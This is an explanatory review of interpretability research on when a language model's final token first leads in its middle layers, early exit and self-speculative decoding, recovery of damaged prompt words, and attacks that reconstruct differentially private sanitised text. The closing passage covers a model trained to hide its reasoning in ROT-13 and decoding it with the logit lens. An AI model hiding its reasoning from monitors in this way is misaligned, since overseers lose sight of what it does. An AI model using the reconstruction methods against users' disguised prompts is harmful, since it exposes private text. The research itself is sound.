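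This is limited support for the still-disputed idea that harder problems use more layers. Curth and colleagues scored the correct answer instead of the model's own final token. The models solved far fewer of the long stories, so the curves being compared would end at different heights. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, that found no such pattern in mathematics and multi-step questions. Those studies averaged over many answer tokens, which could hide an effect present at only a few.

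In Phi-4-Reasoning, a correct answer can also lose its lead by the last layer. On ten-step stories, the correct relation led in up to 50% of cases at middle layers but in only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on.

Work on larger reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, measures something slightly different. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared whole probability distributions and not just top tokens. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

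$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Chen and colleagues treated a token as settled at the first layer where the divergence from the final distribution fell to 0.5 or below. They called a token "deep-thinking" if it settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers, or layer 31 and later in OpenAI's 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B.

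Their measure is closer to first appearance than to saturation, because the result doesn't change if later layers depart from the final distribution. A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that a layer has the same top token as the last layer. If one layer gives "Paris" 60% and "Rome" 40%, and the last layer reverses them, the divergence is only about 0.03 bits.

In a sample answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. Text after operators such as "+" and "=" settled late, as did the answer "13" when it first appeared. As "13" was repeated, it settled at progressively earlier layers. This matches the pattern Gupta and colleagues found in smaller models, though one answer is weak evidence for a general rule.

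Chen and colleagues had broader data on whole responses, covering eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be correct more often. The correlation between that share and accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with −0.594 for response length. But each correlation rests on five groups of responses, and individual correlations range from −0.66 to 0.98. The result also doesn't show that harder questions use more depth. If they did, responses with a larger share of these tokens would tend to come from the questions models most often get wrong, which would lower the correlation.

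The eventual answer may also be detectable long before the model writes it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes (small trained classifiers) that predict the final multiple-choice answer from layers 20 to 60 of DeepSeek-R1. On general-knowledge questions, some beat the 28% chance level while the model was still processing the question. On harder graduate-level science questions, the answer became detectable much more gradually, but the probes were also at a disadvantage there because they were trained on the general-knowledge set. The probes predict an answer that may be hundreds of tokens away, so they don't measure when the next token takes the lead.

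### Instruction-tuned models

Gupta and colleagues' four models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. Measurements on models trained to follow instructions mostly cover a narrower task, choosing from a fixed list of answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four such models multiple-choice questions, applied the logit lens, and ranked only the letters A to D. For each model they looked for the layer at which the average rank of its eventual choice improved most. The last column gives that average rank at the layer in question, on a set of science questions called QASC:

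| Model | Layer of largest improvement | Average rank of eventual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 1.04 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 1.56 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe this layer as the point where a model commits to its answer. That description fits Qwen3-4B well. On everyday-knowledge questions, its accuracy averaged 26%, about chance, before the layer and 87% from there on. The description fits Llama less well. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, the letter Llama eventually chose had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer, so it was often still behind another option. An average rank of 1 would mean the eventual choice already led on every question, and random ordering would give 2.5.

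The layer where the final token took the lead was mostly the same across four sets of 100 questions, and it usually didn't change after further training. The larger models reached it earlier, but the four models came from four developers, so differences in training could also explain this. In a brief look at written solutions to arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's top token also stabilised near layer 25.

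Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their older models. The valid options moved near the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and the order among them changed later. On questions about whether a review was positive or negative, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative", on average, until the last layer. An observer who saw "positive" in an earlier layer would therefore have learned very little about the review.

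The picture changes when all tokens compete. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, ran Qwen3-8B on 5,000 prompts that asked for yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score. It has 36 layers, like Qwen3-4B. They measured how often the logit lens showed the final token:

| After layer | 22 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
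| Agreement rate | Near 0% | 1.4% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 63.4% | 78.4% |

Picking yes or no at random would match the final token about half the time, so a rate near zero shows that the top tokens at layer 22 were evidently not valid answers. Even one layer before the end, more than a fifth of the readings differed from the final token. Layer 25 in one Qwen model and layer 33 in the other are therefore compatible, because ranking only the valid answers makes the choice appear earlier, as in the counting example.

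Even when agreement is low, the state can also hold much of what the answer requires, in a form that the logit lens can't turn into the right token. On a separate set of 231 questions, stopping at layer 23 and choosing the highest-scoring valid answer gave 36.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the full model. Guan and colleagues then trained a converter that passed the layer-23 state to the last 13 layers of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy rose to 64.5%, although the small model scored only 48.1% by itself.

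Models that take in speech vary just as much. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a layer as correct if the final token is among its top three. Qwen2.5-Omni reaches 40% in its middle layers and approaches 100% some way after layer 21. Kimi-Audio stays at zero until layer 19, then rises steeply from layer 21.

### Training can move the lead earlier

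Part of this variation comes from training. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) explain saturation by the angle between a middle hidden state and the last one. As the angle narrows, the model's usual output step gives the eventual prediction a higher probability. They prove that the angle shrinks from layer to layer if the states follow a shortest path, which they do only approximately in real models.

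They then trained models to predict well from every layer through the same output step, and more predictions settled early. Most of their tests used image classifiers, but some used the language models BERT and GPT-2. Curth and colleagues saw a related effect. When they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the answers became readable in much earlier layers. When they adjusted only the attention parts with LoRA, a lighter method, the depth at which answers became readable hardly changed. A developer who trains a model to answer from its middle layers, to save computation, would probably also make those layers easier for an outsider to read.

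A claim that the final token "often" leads should therefore specify the kind of token and the depth. It is fair to say that determiners, punctuation and the last part of a familiar name often lead in the first half of the layers, though some of these early leads may be default predictions that happen to be right. Nouns, verbs and the opening token of a fact usually take the lead between about 60% and 85% of the way through the layers. For a chosen answer in Qwen3-8B, the final token ranks first in the whole vocabulary more than half the time only in the last four layers.

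## Does decoding from an early layer produce the same text as normal generation?

There are two ways to decode a whole reply from a middle layer. In a passive reading, the full model writes the reply while an observer decodes the middle layer at each step. The software appends the full model's token, so the model computes the next hidden state from the correct text even if the observer misread the last token. In early exit, the software skips the remaining layers and appends the middle layer's top token. If that token is wrong, the model computes every later token from text it would not normally have written.

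Suppose the full model would continue "She lives in" with "New York City". A middle layer ranks "London" first at the first step, but agrees with the full model at the next two. A passive observer would read "London York City", which is incoherent but has two of the three tokens right. Early exit would append "London" and continue from it, perhaps with ", England", producing fluent text that matches none of the three tokens.

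The agreement rates in the previous section come from passive readings, which don't feed a layer's top token back into the model. Gupta and colleagues call some of their measurements "early exiting experiments", but these also only count how often a layer's top token matches the final token.

Someone eavesdropping on a three-way split also reads passively, because the user's device finishes the computation and chooses each token. If the service used early exit with greedy decoding, an eavesdropper at the exit layer could read the reply without error, because that layer's top tokens would be the reply.

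### How errors add up

If a layer's token matches the model's final token at a fraction $a$ of positions, and errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ tokens of a reply match is $a^n$. For a 50-token reply, that is about 8% when $a$ is 95% and 61% when $a$ is 99%. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives a more general formula, which multiplies together a separate match probability for each position.

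This chance is the same for passive reading and early exit, because both work from identical text until the first error. After that they differ. A passive observer gets $an$ tokens right on average, wherever the errors fall. Early exit is sure to match the full model only up to its first error, which gives an average matching run of

$$\frac{a(1-a^n)}{1-a}$$

For a 50-token reply, the numbers are:

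| Agreement rate | Chance that all 50 match | Tokens a passive observer gets right | Tokens early exit matches before its first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 40 | 4 |
| 95% | 8% | 47.5 | 17.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 49.5 | 39 |

At 95% agreement, the observer misreads two or three tokens, but early exit leaves the original text about a third of the way through.

Real errors aren't independent. If they cluster in a few difficult replies, more of the other replies will be perfect than the table suggests. Two texts can also differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "the concert was wonderful and long" and "the concert was long and wonderful", which diverge at the fourth word.

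### How early exit works

CALM, a method by Schuster and colleagues, is an early example of exiting at a different layer for each token. After each layer, the software decodes the hidden state and calculates a confidence score, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, the software outputs the top token. Otherwise it runs the next layer.

An early layer can strongly favor a token that differs from the model's final output. In the earlier three-token logit lens example, "the" led by 34 percentage points at layer 1, and "Paris" led by only 15 at layer 2. With a threshold of 30 points, the model would stop at layer 1 and output "the", although it would output "Paris" if it ran all its layers.

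Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, found the same problem in a real model writing a blog post about Hawaii. Shallow layers gave high probabilities to wrong tokens at several difficult positions, including "H" (the start of "Hawaii") and "tropical", even though Wen and Feng had trained a separate output matrix for each layer. To correct this, they flatten the probabilities before checking them against the threshold, most strongly in the shallowest layers.

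Early exit also leaves gaps in the KV cache. If a token exits at layer 10, it has no hidden states above that layer, and therefore no keys or values there. A later token that runs to layer 20 needs those keys and values for attention. CALM fills the gap by copying the exited token's last hidden state to the skipped layers and computing keys and values from it with each layer's matrices.

Schuster and colleagues tested this on news summaries with a version of T5, which processes the article in one stack of layers and generates the summary in another stack of eight. To isolate the effect of the copied states, they used an oracle, an exit rule that is given the final layer's token in advance and stops at the first layer that predicts it. The model used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared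 with 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the keys and values directly instead of recomputing them, the score fell to 23.02.

So the gaps don't have to ruin the text if the software fills them properly. No real system could use this oracle to save time, though, because finding the final token requires running every layer. Schuster and colleagues had also trained all eight layers to produce usable output.

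The researchers then changed single tokens at different points in a summary and let the full model write the rest. Changes near the beginning did more damage because more text followed them. Swapping in the first layer's choice did less harm than swapping in the full model's tenth choice, since the trained first layer was mostly right. CALM therefore requires more confidence at the start of a reply than towards the end.

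### Why exits usually need training

Without such training, early exit can fail almost completely. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, stopped Llama2-7B after 16 of its 32 layers and compared its accuracy with that of the full model. They repeated the test after further training intended to make early exits work:

| Test | Full model | Layer 16, untrained | Layer 16, trained |
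|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 46.0% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| TriviaQA (open answers) | 58.5% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| NaturalQuestions (open answers) | 25.1% | 0.06% | 4.1% |

Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast between the tests. An open answer takes several tokens, so an error in one can carry over to the next, while a multiple-choice answer is a single token. The model also chooses a multiple-choice answer from only a few options, rather than from the whole vocabulary. Both reasons are plausible, but the table doesn't separate their effects. In longer samples, the untrained Llama2-7B stopped at layer 20 wrote "bridge" over and over.

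Their method randomly skips layers during training, later ones more often, and trains every layer to predict the next token through the same unembedding matrix. This can make the full model less accurate. Llama2-7B's MMLU score at the last layer fell from 46.0% to 43.1%, and Llama3-8B's fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

Newer models may be even less suited to untrained exits. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, used an oracle that compared each layer's scores with the final scores and stopped once they were similar enough. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most computation while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. On 100 MMLU questions, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, at 7.3%.

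These figures can understate how early the final token appears, because the rule stops only once all the scores have become similar, which can happen long after the right token ranks first. Schuster and colleagues' oracle stopped as soon as the top token matched the final one, so it could exit much earlier on the same hidden states. The result for Qwen2-7B, which could skip nothing on MMLU, is also hard to interpret because the full model scored only 24%, about the same as guessing.

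Wei and colleagues think that better training leaves models with fewer redundant layers. As evidence, they compared saved versions of Pythia-12B and found that its middle layers became less similar to its last layer during training. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B. But larger models generally suited early exit better than smaller ones from the same family.

### Drafting early and checking later

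Self-speculative decoding produces the same text as normal generation while keeping much of the speed of early exit. The early layers draft several tokens. The software then passes all the drafted positions through the remaining layers at once, which takes about as long as processing a single token. It keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's choice, discards the rest and begins another draft.

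With greedy decoding, the result is the same text that the full model would have written alone. For sampled text, the software accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)}{p_{\text{early}}(x)}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in a way that keeps the overall output probabilities exactly those of the full model.

The later layers correct the draft, so the output matches normal generation whether or not the early layers had the right tokens. The acceptance rate, the share of drafted tokens that the full model keeps, is better evidence of the early layers' accuracy. Under greedy decoding, it measures how often their token matches the final one during generation.

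Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PPSD*, measured it with the first 8 of the 32 layers of Vicuna 7B, a chat model, followed by one extra layer trained to produce drafts. They varied the number of tokens drafted before each check. The figures in brackets are the rates that the independence formula predicts from the top row:

| Tokens per draft | News summaries | Maths problems | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
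| 1 | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| 5 | 36% (36%) | 47% (41%) | 53% (55%) |
| 10 | 22% (20%) | 29% (24%) | 35% (37%) |

The simple calculation works well here. The full model keeps only about two tokens from a ten-token draft of a news summary, although the early layers predict two in three tokens correctly when the preceding text is right. The lower rows count every token after the first error as rejected, even if it would have matched. The top row describes an eavesdropper's situation, because the text before each prediction is always correct.

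However, the acceptance rate depends heavily on the extra layer. On maths problems, it was 72% with that layer and 32% with a simpler output head that had no additional layer. An eavesdropper who trained a similar layer could presumably benefit in the same way. But the added layer does its own computation, so we can't conclude from the 72% rate that the answer was already present after layer 8. The acceptance rule also allows for sampling, so these rates may not exactly equal the agreement rate.

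Long drafts can slow generation down. On news summaries, Li and colleagues found that drafting ten tokens at a time made generation 27% slower than normal. Their own method starts drafting the next token while the later layers are still checking the current one. With the same early layers, it generated text 1.83 times as fast as normal, but it needs several processors.

Wen and Feng instead stop drafting when the text becomes difficult. Their software drafts up to eight tokens but checks the draft sooner if a token doesn't reach the confidence threshold by layer 10. With Vicuna 7B, the full model accepted an average of 3.1 tokens per round in conversations and 6.4 in translations, and generation was 2.15 times as fast overall.

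Early layers can therefore produce several correct tokens in a row when the software picks stretches that are easy to predict. In the Hawaii example, the tokens from "aw" to "the" settled in early layers, while the "H" before them needed the deep layers. This fits the earlier finding that the first token of a name tends to become the top prediction at a much later layer than the rest of the name.

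### What the later layers still do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. They ran most of these tests on ten grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed much of the later computation. Skipping one in the second half changed little in the other layers, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping a first-half layer did.

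Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model now made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. Using the logit lens, they also found that each layer's top five tokens begin to converge on the final top five around the model's midpoint. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and computes little that later tokens use.

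This may help explain why copied states did so little harm in CALM. If deep layers at one position barely affect later positions, a rough substitute for their hidden states may be good enough. This is only a guess, because the models are very different.

The later layers can affect the text even when they adjust probabilities only slightly. Raising a token's probability from 49% to 51%, for example, can change which token ranks first. Early exit then appends a different token from the one normal generation would choose, and the rest of the reply may follow from it.

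Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a more detailed division of the layers into four stages:

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines word pieces and nearby words into units | Attention is mostly local, and removing the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning and context | Simple classifiers extract more information from the states, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
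| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, readings approach the final prediction, and units that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unneeded information and adjusts confidence | Units that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The "units" in the table are single neurons in the MLPs. Neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. Neurons that suppress them are most common in the last few layers, where they may rule out unsuitable tokens or reduce confidence in the most likely one. In some Pythia models, the probabilities become more spread out again near the last layer, which supports the second possibility.

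Lad and colleagues based the scheme on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They warn that the stages can overlap and that the averages may not describe how a model processes any particular kind of token. The table is therefore only a rough guide to when predictions form, and an observer can't use it to determine whether a given word has reached its final rank.

The "robustness" in their title refers to another experiment, in which they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Accuracy fell least when the middle layers were changed. But the remaining layers still ran after each deletion and could make up for some of the loss. Early exit removes all the later layers, so a model can lose little accuracy when any one middle layer is deleted and still produce nonsense when stopped halfway.

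### Does early appearance mean the choice is settled?

Greedy decoding normally gives the same result each time, so in one sense the prompt determines the next token before the first layer runs. It is more useful to ask at which layer the hidden state at the last position becomes enough to determine the answer, even if the rest of the prompt would lead to a different one. Researchers can test this with activation patching.

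In the patching experiment by Gupta and colleagues described earlier, late patches carried answers from a sentiment question into MMLU questions. Early patches did not, because the remaining layers could still gather information about the MMLU question from other positions.

The experiment is good causal evidence that the type of answer becomes fixed partway through the model. It doesn't show when the model chooses between "positive" and "negative", because Gupta and colleagues counted either word as a success. Their lens readings suggest that this choice comes later. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's leading option kept changing after all four letters had reached the top ranks, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

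Curth and colleagues ran a patching test that examines the model's choice of answer more directly. They changed one relation in their short family stories, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changed too. They then ran the changed story with one hidden state copied from the original. If copying the state at the last position restores the original answer, that state already contains the necessary information about the relation, and no later layer overrides it.

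In longer stories, information generally began to move between positions at earlier layers, and the models used more layers to combine it. But this test measures when the information arrives, which may be before any lens can show the answer. A hidden state can therefore determine the final token while a lens still ranks another token first.

The final token can also rank first in an early layer and then temporarily lose the lead. Elhoushi and colleagues decoded every layer of Llama1-7B as it completed a short Python function. At one position, the final token "range" ranked first as early as layer 7, lost the lead between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it, much as "14" did in the counting example.

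In the same example, the model needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. Some easy tokens also appeared late, and the "for" that begins a loop appeared only at the last layer.

The first appearance of the final token is therefore not evidence that later layers will keep it. Early exit needs another signal, such as a confidence score, or a check by the later layers. An eavesdropper needs neither, because reading a token that later layers replace gives them only one wrong word and doesn't change the next hidden state.

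## Are damaged words in the input restored in the middle layers?

A language model can often answer a question correctly even when some of its words are misspelled, broken up or missing. This may be because the model rebuilds the original words in its hidden states before it works out a reply. These words would belong to the prompt, unlike the early tokens discussed so far, which belong to the reply. Rebuilding them could matter for privacy, because some software replaces sensitive words in prompts before sending them. If the model restored the sensitive words, someone with access to its middle layers might be able to read them.

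How much a model can restore depends on how much of the word survives. A word spelled out letter by letter still has all its letters, but if the word is deleted, the model can only infer it from the surrounding text.

### Words split into single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models text split into single characters, so "natural" became seven tokens instead of one. To look for the whole-word token in the hidden states, they took each layer's hidden state at every character, multiplied it by the model's input embedding matrix, and listed the five highest-scoring tokens.

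Let $T$ be the set of different tokens that the text would normally produce, and $P^{(\ell)}$ the set of all tokens on the lists at layer $\ell$. The recovery score is the share of the normal tokens that appear on the lists:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

Suppose "What is natural gas?" normally produces five tokens. If four of them appear anywhere on a layer's lists, the score is 80%.

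Yang and colleagues tested three chat models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, without any extra training. These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Highest recovery score at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

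Across all four sets of questions, the highest scores ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. In Gemma, most words became readable in the early layers and stayed readable. In Llama, about a quarter became readable early, and most of the rest did so in a sharp rise in the middle-to-late layers. Each model's pattern was similar for every set.

A high recovery score doesn't guarantee a good answer. More words became readable in Llama than in Qwen, but Llama lost far more accuracy. The timing of recovery may be part of the reason, since Yang and colleagues found that larger models in the same family recovered more words early and performed better on single-character input. But timing doesn't explain every difference between families. Mistral-7B had a recovery pattern similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, yet it lost 58.4 percentage points on ARC-Easy. Long words were also harder to recover. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest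 score was 86% for two-character tokens but 39% for tokens of five or more characters.

Yang and colleagues warn that the score can overcount, because it accepts a word found at any position. "What is natural gas?" has 20 characters, so at five tokens per character, each layer gets up to 100 guesses. The state at the end of "natural" might also rank "gas" highly only because the model predicts it as the next word. They therefore repeated the test, counting a word only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Varying the list length from one to 20 tokens didn't change the pattern either.

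To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen layer to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, starting early greatly reduced accuracy even though only a quarter of the words were readable by then. The words that became readable later seem to have had little effect on the answer.

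This is fairly good evidence that the models use the early words, but starting the removal early also alters more layers, which could account for some of the damage. The removed directions came from the output matrix, whereas the recovery score uses the input matrix. These matrices differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so in that model the test didn't remove exactly what the score had measured.

Yang and colleagues also stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. When they did this for "France" in "What is the capital of France?", the probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, followed by "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still ranked capital cities highest, but its predictions no longer clearly identified the country in the question.

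Combining characters into words in this way resembles the detokenisation stage that Lad and colleagues proposed. But it doesn't restore anything missing, and an eavesdropper who had the characters could read them directly.

### Noise between the letters

In a harder test, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of exam questions, to discourage students from pasting the questions into a chatbot (*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*). This turns "The" into six tokens, three of which are noise.

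Splitting the text into single characters lowered large models' accuracy only slightly. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. With one noise character after each real one, it fell to 10.0%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which scored 94.4% on clean text, still scored 88.5% with one noise character and 70.6% with three.

Some of this restoration takes place in the reply. With its thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-30B wrote a cleaned-up version of the question in 67% of its replies. Only a third of those versions were accurate, but when one was, the final answer was right 93% of the time. Adding one example of a cleaned-up question to the prompt raised overall accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. A correct answer to a damaged prompt therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states contained the original words before the model began to write. An eavesdropper who could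 see a reply with an accurate cleaned-up question could also recover the text from it without using the hidden states.

Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that the layers also filter out noise gradually. As evidence, they report that the hidden states for clean and noisy text had a similarity above 0.6 in most layers, and that some attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) attended mainly to the real characters. They did not decode words from the hidden states, and two states can be similar even if the original word can't be read from either.

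### Misspelled, replaced and deleted words

Single-character text keeps every letter of the original. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) removed some of the information by deleting words, replacing them with common ones such as "the" and "of", or shuffling their inner letters. In a fourth condition, they inserted irrelevant sentences. They tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, everyday-knowledge questions and questions about a short passage. They asked for only the answer and capped replies at 32 tokens, so the models had little room to write out a corrected question.

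Deletions and replacements did the most harm, misspellings less, and irrelevant sentences the least. One question began "George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them" and asked which skin surface would produce the most heat. Replacing words changed the opening to "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them".

Garg and Beck counted a prompt as repaired if the model still gave the right answer. They never damaged the answer options, and they left the answer intact in the passages. A model could choose "dry palms" over "palms covered with oil" because "warm" and "rubbing" were still in the question, without restoring the damaged words. It wouldn't need to restore "George", for example, although an eavesdropper might want a name.

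They also trained two small models, with 4 and 10 layers of attention and no MLPs, on undamaged number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros and tested whether the models could predict the next number. The 10-layer model was right 95% of the time when 10% of the numbers were damaged, 67% at 30% and 23% at 50%. It can't have learned to cope with damage by training on damaged sequences. But the last number was always intact, so the model could often continue the sequence without restoring anything. If a sequence ends in 749, 787, 826, the gaps are 38 and 39, so the next gap is 40 and the next number is 866, whatever came before.

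Garg and Beck traced the damage through the layers by copying hidden states from a clean run into a damaged one and measuring the change in the correct token's score. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, copying a state at a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as copying one at an undamaged position. A few layers later, copying at undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the output position. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied by task. In those models, Garg and Beck could test for the shift only with replacements and misspellings, because the clean and damaged prompts had to contain the same number of tokens.

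They describe this as repair in two phases, first at the damaged words and later at the output. However, copying in a clean state shows where the damage makes a difference, not whether the model has rebuilt a missing word there. Information from a prompt normally moves towards the output position as it passes through the layers, so the effects of damage would probably move the same way even if the model repaired nothing.

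Comparing the states at the output position for clean and damaged inputs is more informative. In the 10-layer model, their cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) stayed near 0.95 when the model gave the right answer and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. The difference was less clear in the pretrained models, especially for misspellings and irrelevant sentences, where the two states often stayed close even when the answer was wrong.

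Garg and Beck also trained classifiers on the first layer's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would fail. Their ROC-AUC averaged 0.78, which means that, given a random prompt the model fails on and a random one it gets right, a classifier gives the failure a higher risk score 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model.

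Part of the 0.78 may reflect how badly damaged each prompt was. The test combined light and heavy damage, and heavily damaged prompts fail more often. Garg and Beck avoided this problem in their small models by also testing each level of damage separately.

Another set of classifiers could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. On the science questions, their average ROC-AUC was at least 0.95 at every layer tested, including the late ones. The models therefore don't turn a damaged prompt's hidden state back into that of the clean prompt, even though they often give the same answer to both.

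### Prompts disguised before sending

Text sanitisation damages prompts on purpose. Software on the user's device replaces words before the prompt leaves, often at random and under a rule called differential privacy. In the version used for single words, two possible originals $x$ and $x'$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=z]}{\Pr[M(x')=z]} \le e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}$$

for every replacement $z$. Here $M$ is the random replacement method, $d$ is the distance in meaning between the two words, and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise. If $\varepsilon d$ is 1, a given replacement can be at most 2.7 times as likely for one original as for the other. If it is 3, the limit is about 20 times.

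The replacements are independent, so the surrounding words still give clues. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can use these clues to rebuild the text. The attacker, who knows the replacement method and the budget, sanitises three similar texts and puts the before-and-after pairs into a prompt. The model then uses these examples to reconstruct the target text. The attack uses only prompting, not hidden states, so anyone who obtains the sanitised text can try it with an ordinary chatbot.

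Meisenbacher and colleagues used four methods to sanitise restaurant and business reviews, posts from a mental health forum, and emails from the company Enron, then had four language models rewrite the sanitised texts. The rewritten texts were nearly always closer in meaning to the originals than the sanitised ones were. For reviews sanitised with SanText at its strictest setting, rewriting with GPT-4o mini raised the average similarity to the originals from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

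This measures overall meaning, not exact words. In one Enron email, for example, the writer had class all day on a Saturday and suggested dinner with David and Nina. GPT-4o mini's reconstruction from a lightly sanitised version kept Saturday, David and the dinner, but Nina became "Malle", and a line about "poor Hannibal" having a terrible headache replaced the class. "Malle", "Hannibal" and "headache" were random replacements that the model treated as original words. Given a heavily sanitised version made with another method, the model produced a fluent paragraph about Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party.

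Rewriting had a mixed effect on anonymity. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary text to identify authors. With the strictest SanText setting, rewriting by GPT-4o mini raised the classifier's success on Enron emails from 7% to 18%, but lowered it on reviews from 43% to 33%. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 58% on the same reviews. They suggest that users could run such a rewrite themselves before releasing a text, after checking that it helps. They caution that the models may have seen these public datasets in training, which could have affected the results.

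Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, measured how often an attacker recovers the exact word. They proved that the best strategy is to choose the most probable original $x$ given the replacement $y$ and the surrounding sanitised text $c$:

$$\Pr(x \mid y, c) \propto \Pr(y \mid x)\,\Pr(x)\,\Pr(c \mid x, y)$$

The three factors are how often the software turns $x$ into $y$, how common $x$ is, and how well the context fits $x$. The practical version uses the known replacement probabilities, estimates word frequencies from 1,000 similar sentences, and uses a small trained model to assess the context.

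On film reviews sanitised with CusText+ at a budget of 4, the attack recovered 50.3% of the replaced words. It still recovered 47.0% when it considered only the most likely candidate from the first two factors, so that context couldn't change the choice. Context mattered more with SanText+, a version of SanText that concentrates on the most sensitive words.

### Looking for the originals in hidden states

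If the device replaces a word before the model runs, the model computes every hidden state from the disguised text. Those states can't contain any information about the original that isn't already in the disguised text or the model's weights. An attacker who has both could compute the states without intercepting them. The middle layers might still make a good prediction of the original word easier to read, as they can with a likely next token, but that word would be inferred from the disguised text rather than preserved from what the user typed.

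Experiments with codes show that a middle layer can hold plain words when the visible text doesn't. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". When they applied the logit lens as the model wrote, the top token in the middle-to-late layers was often the English word the model was about to write in code. This was most common around layer 58 of 80.

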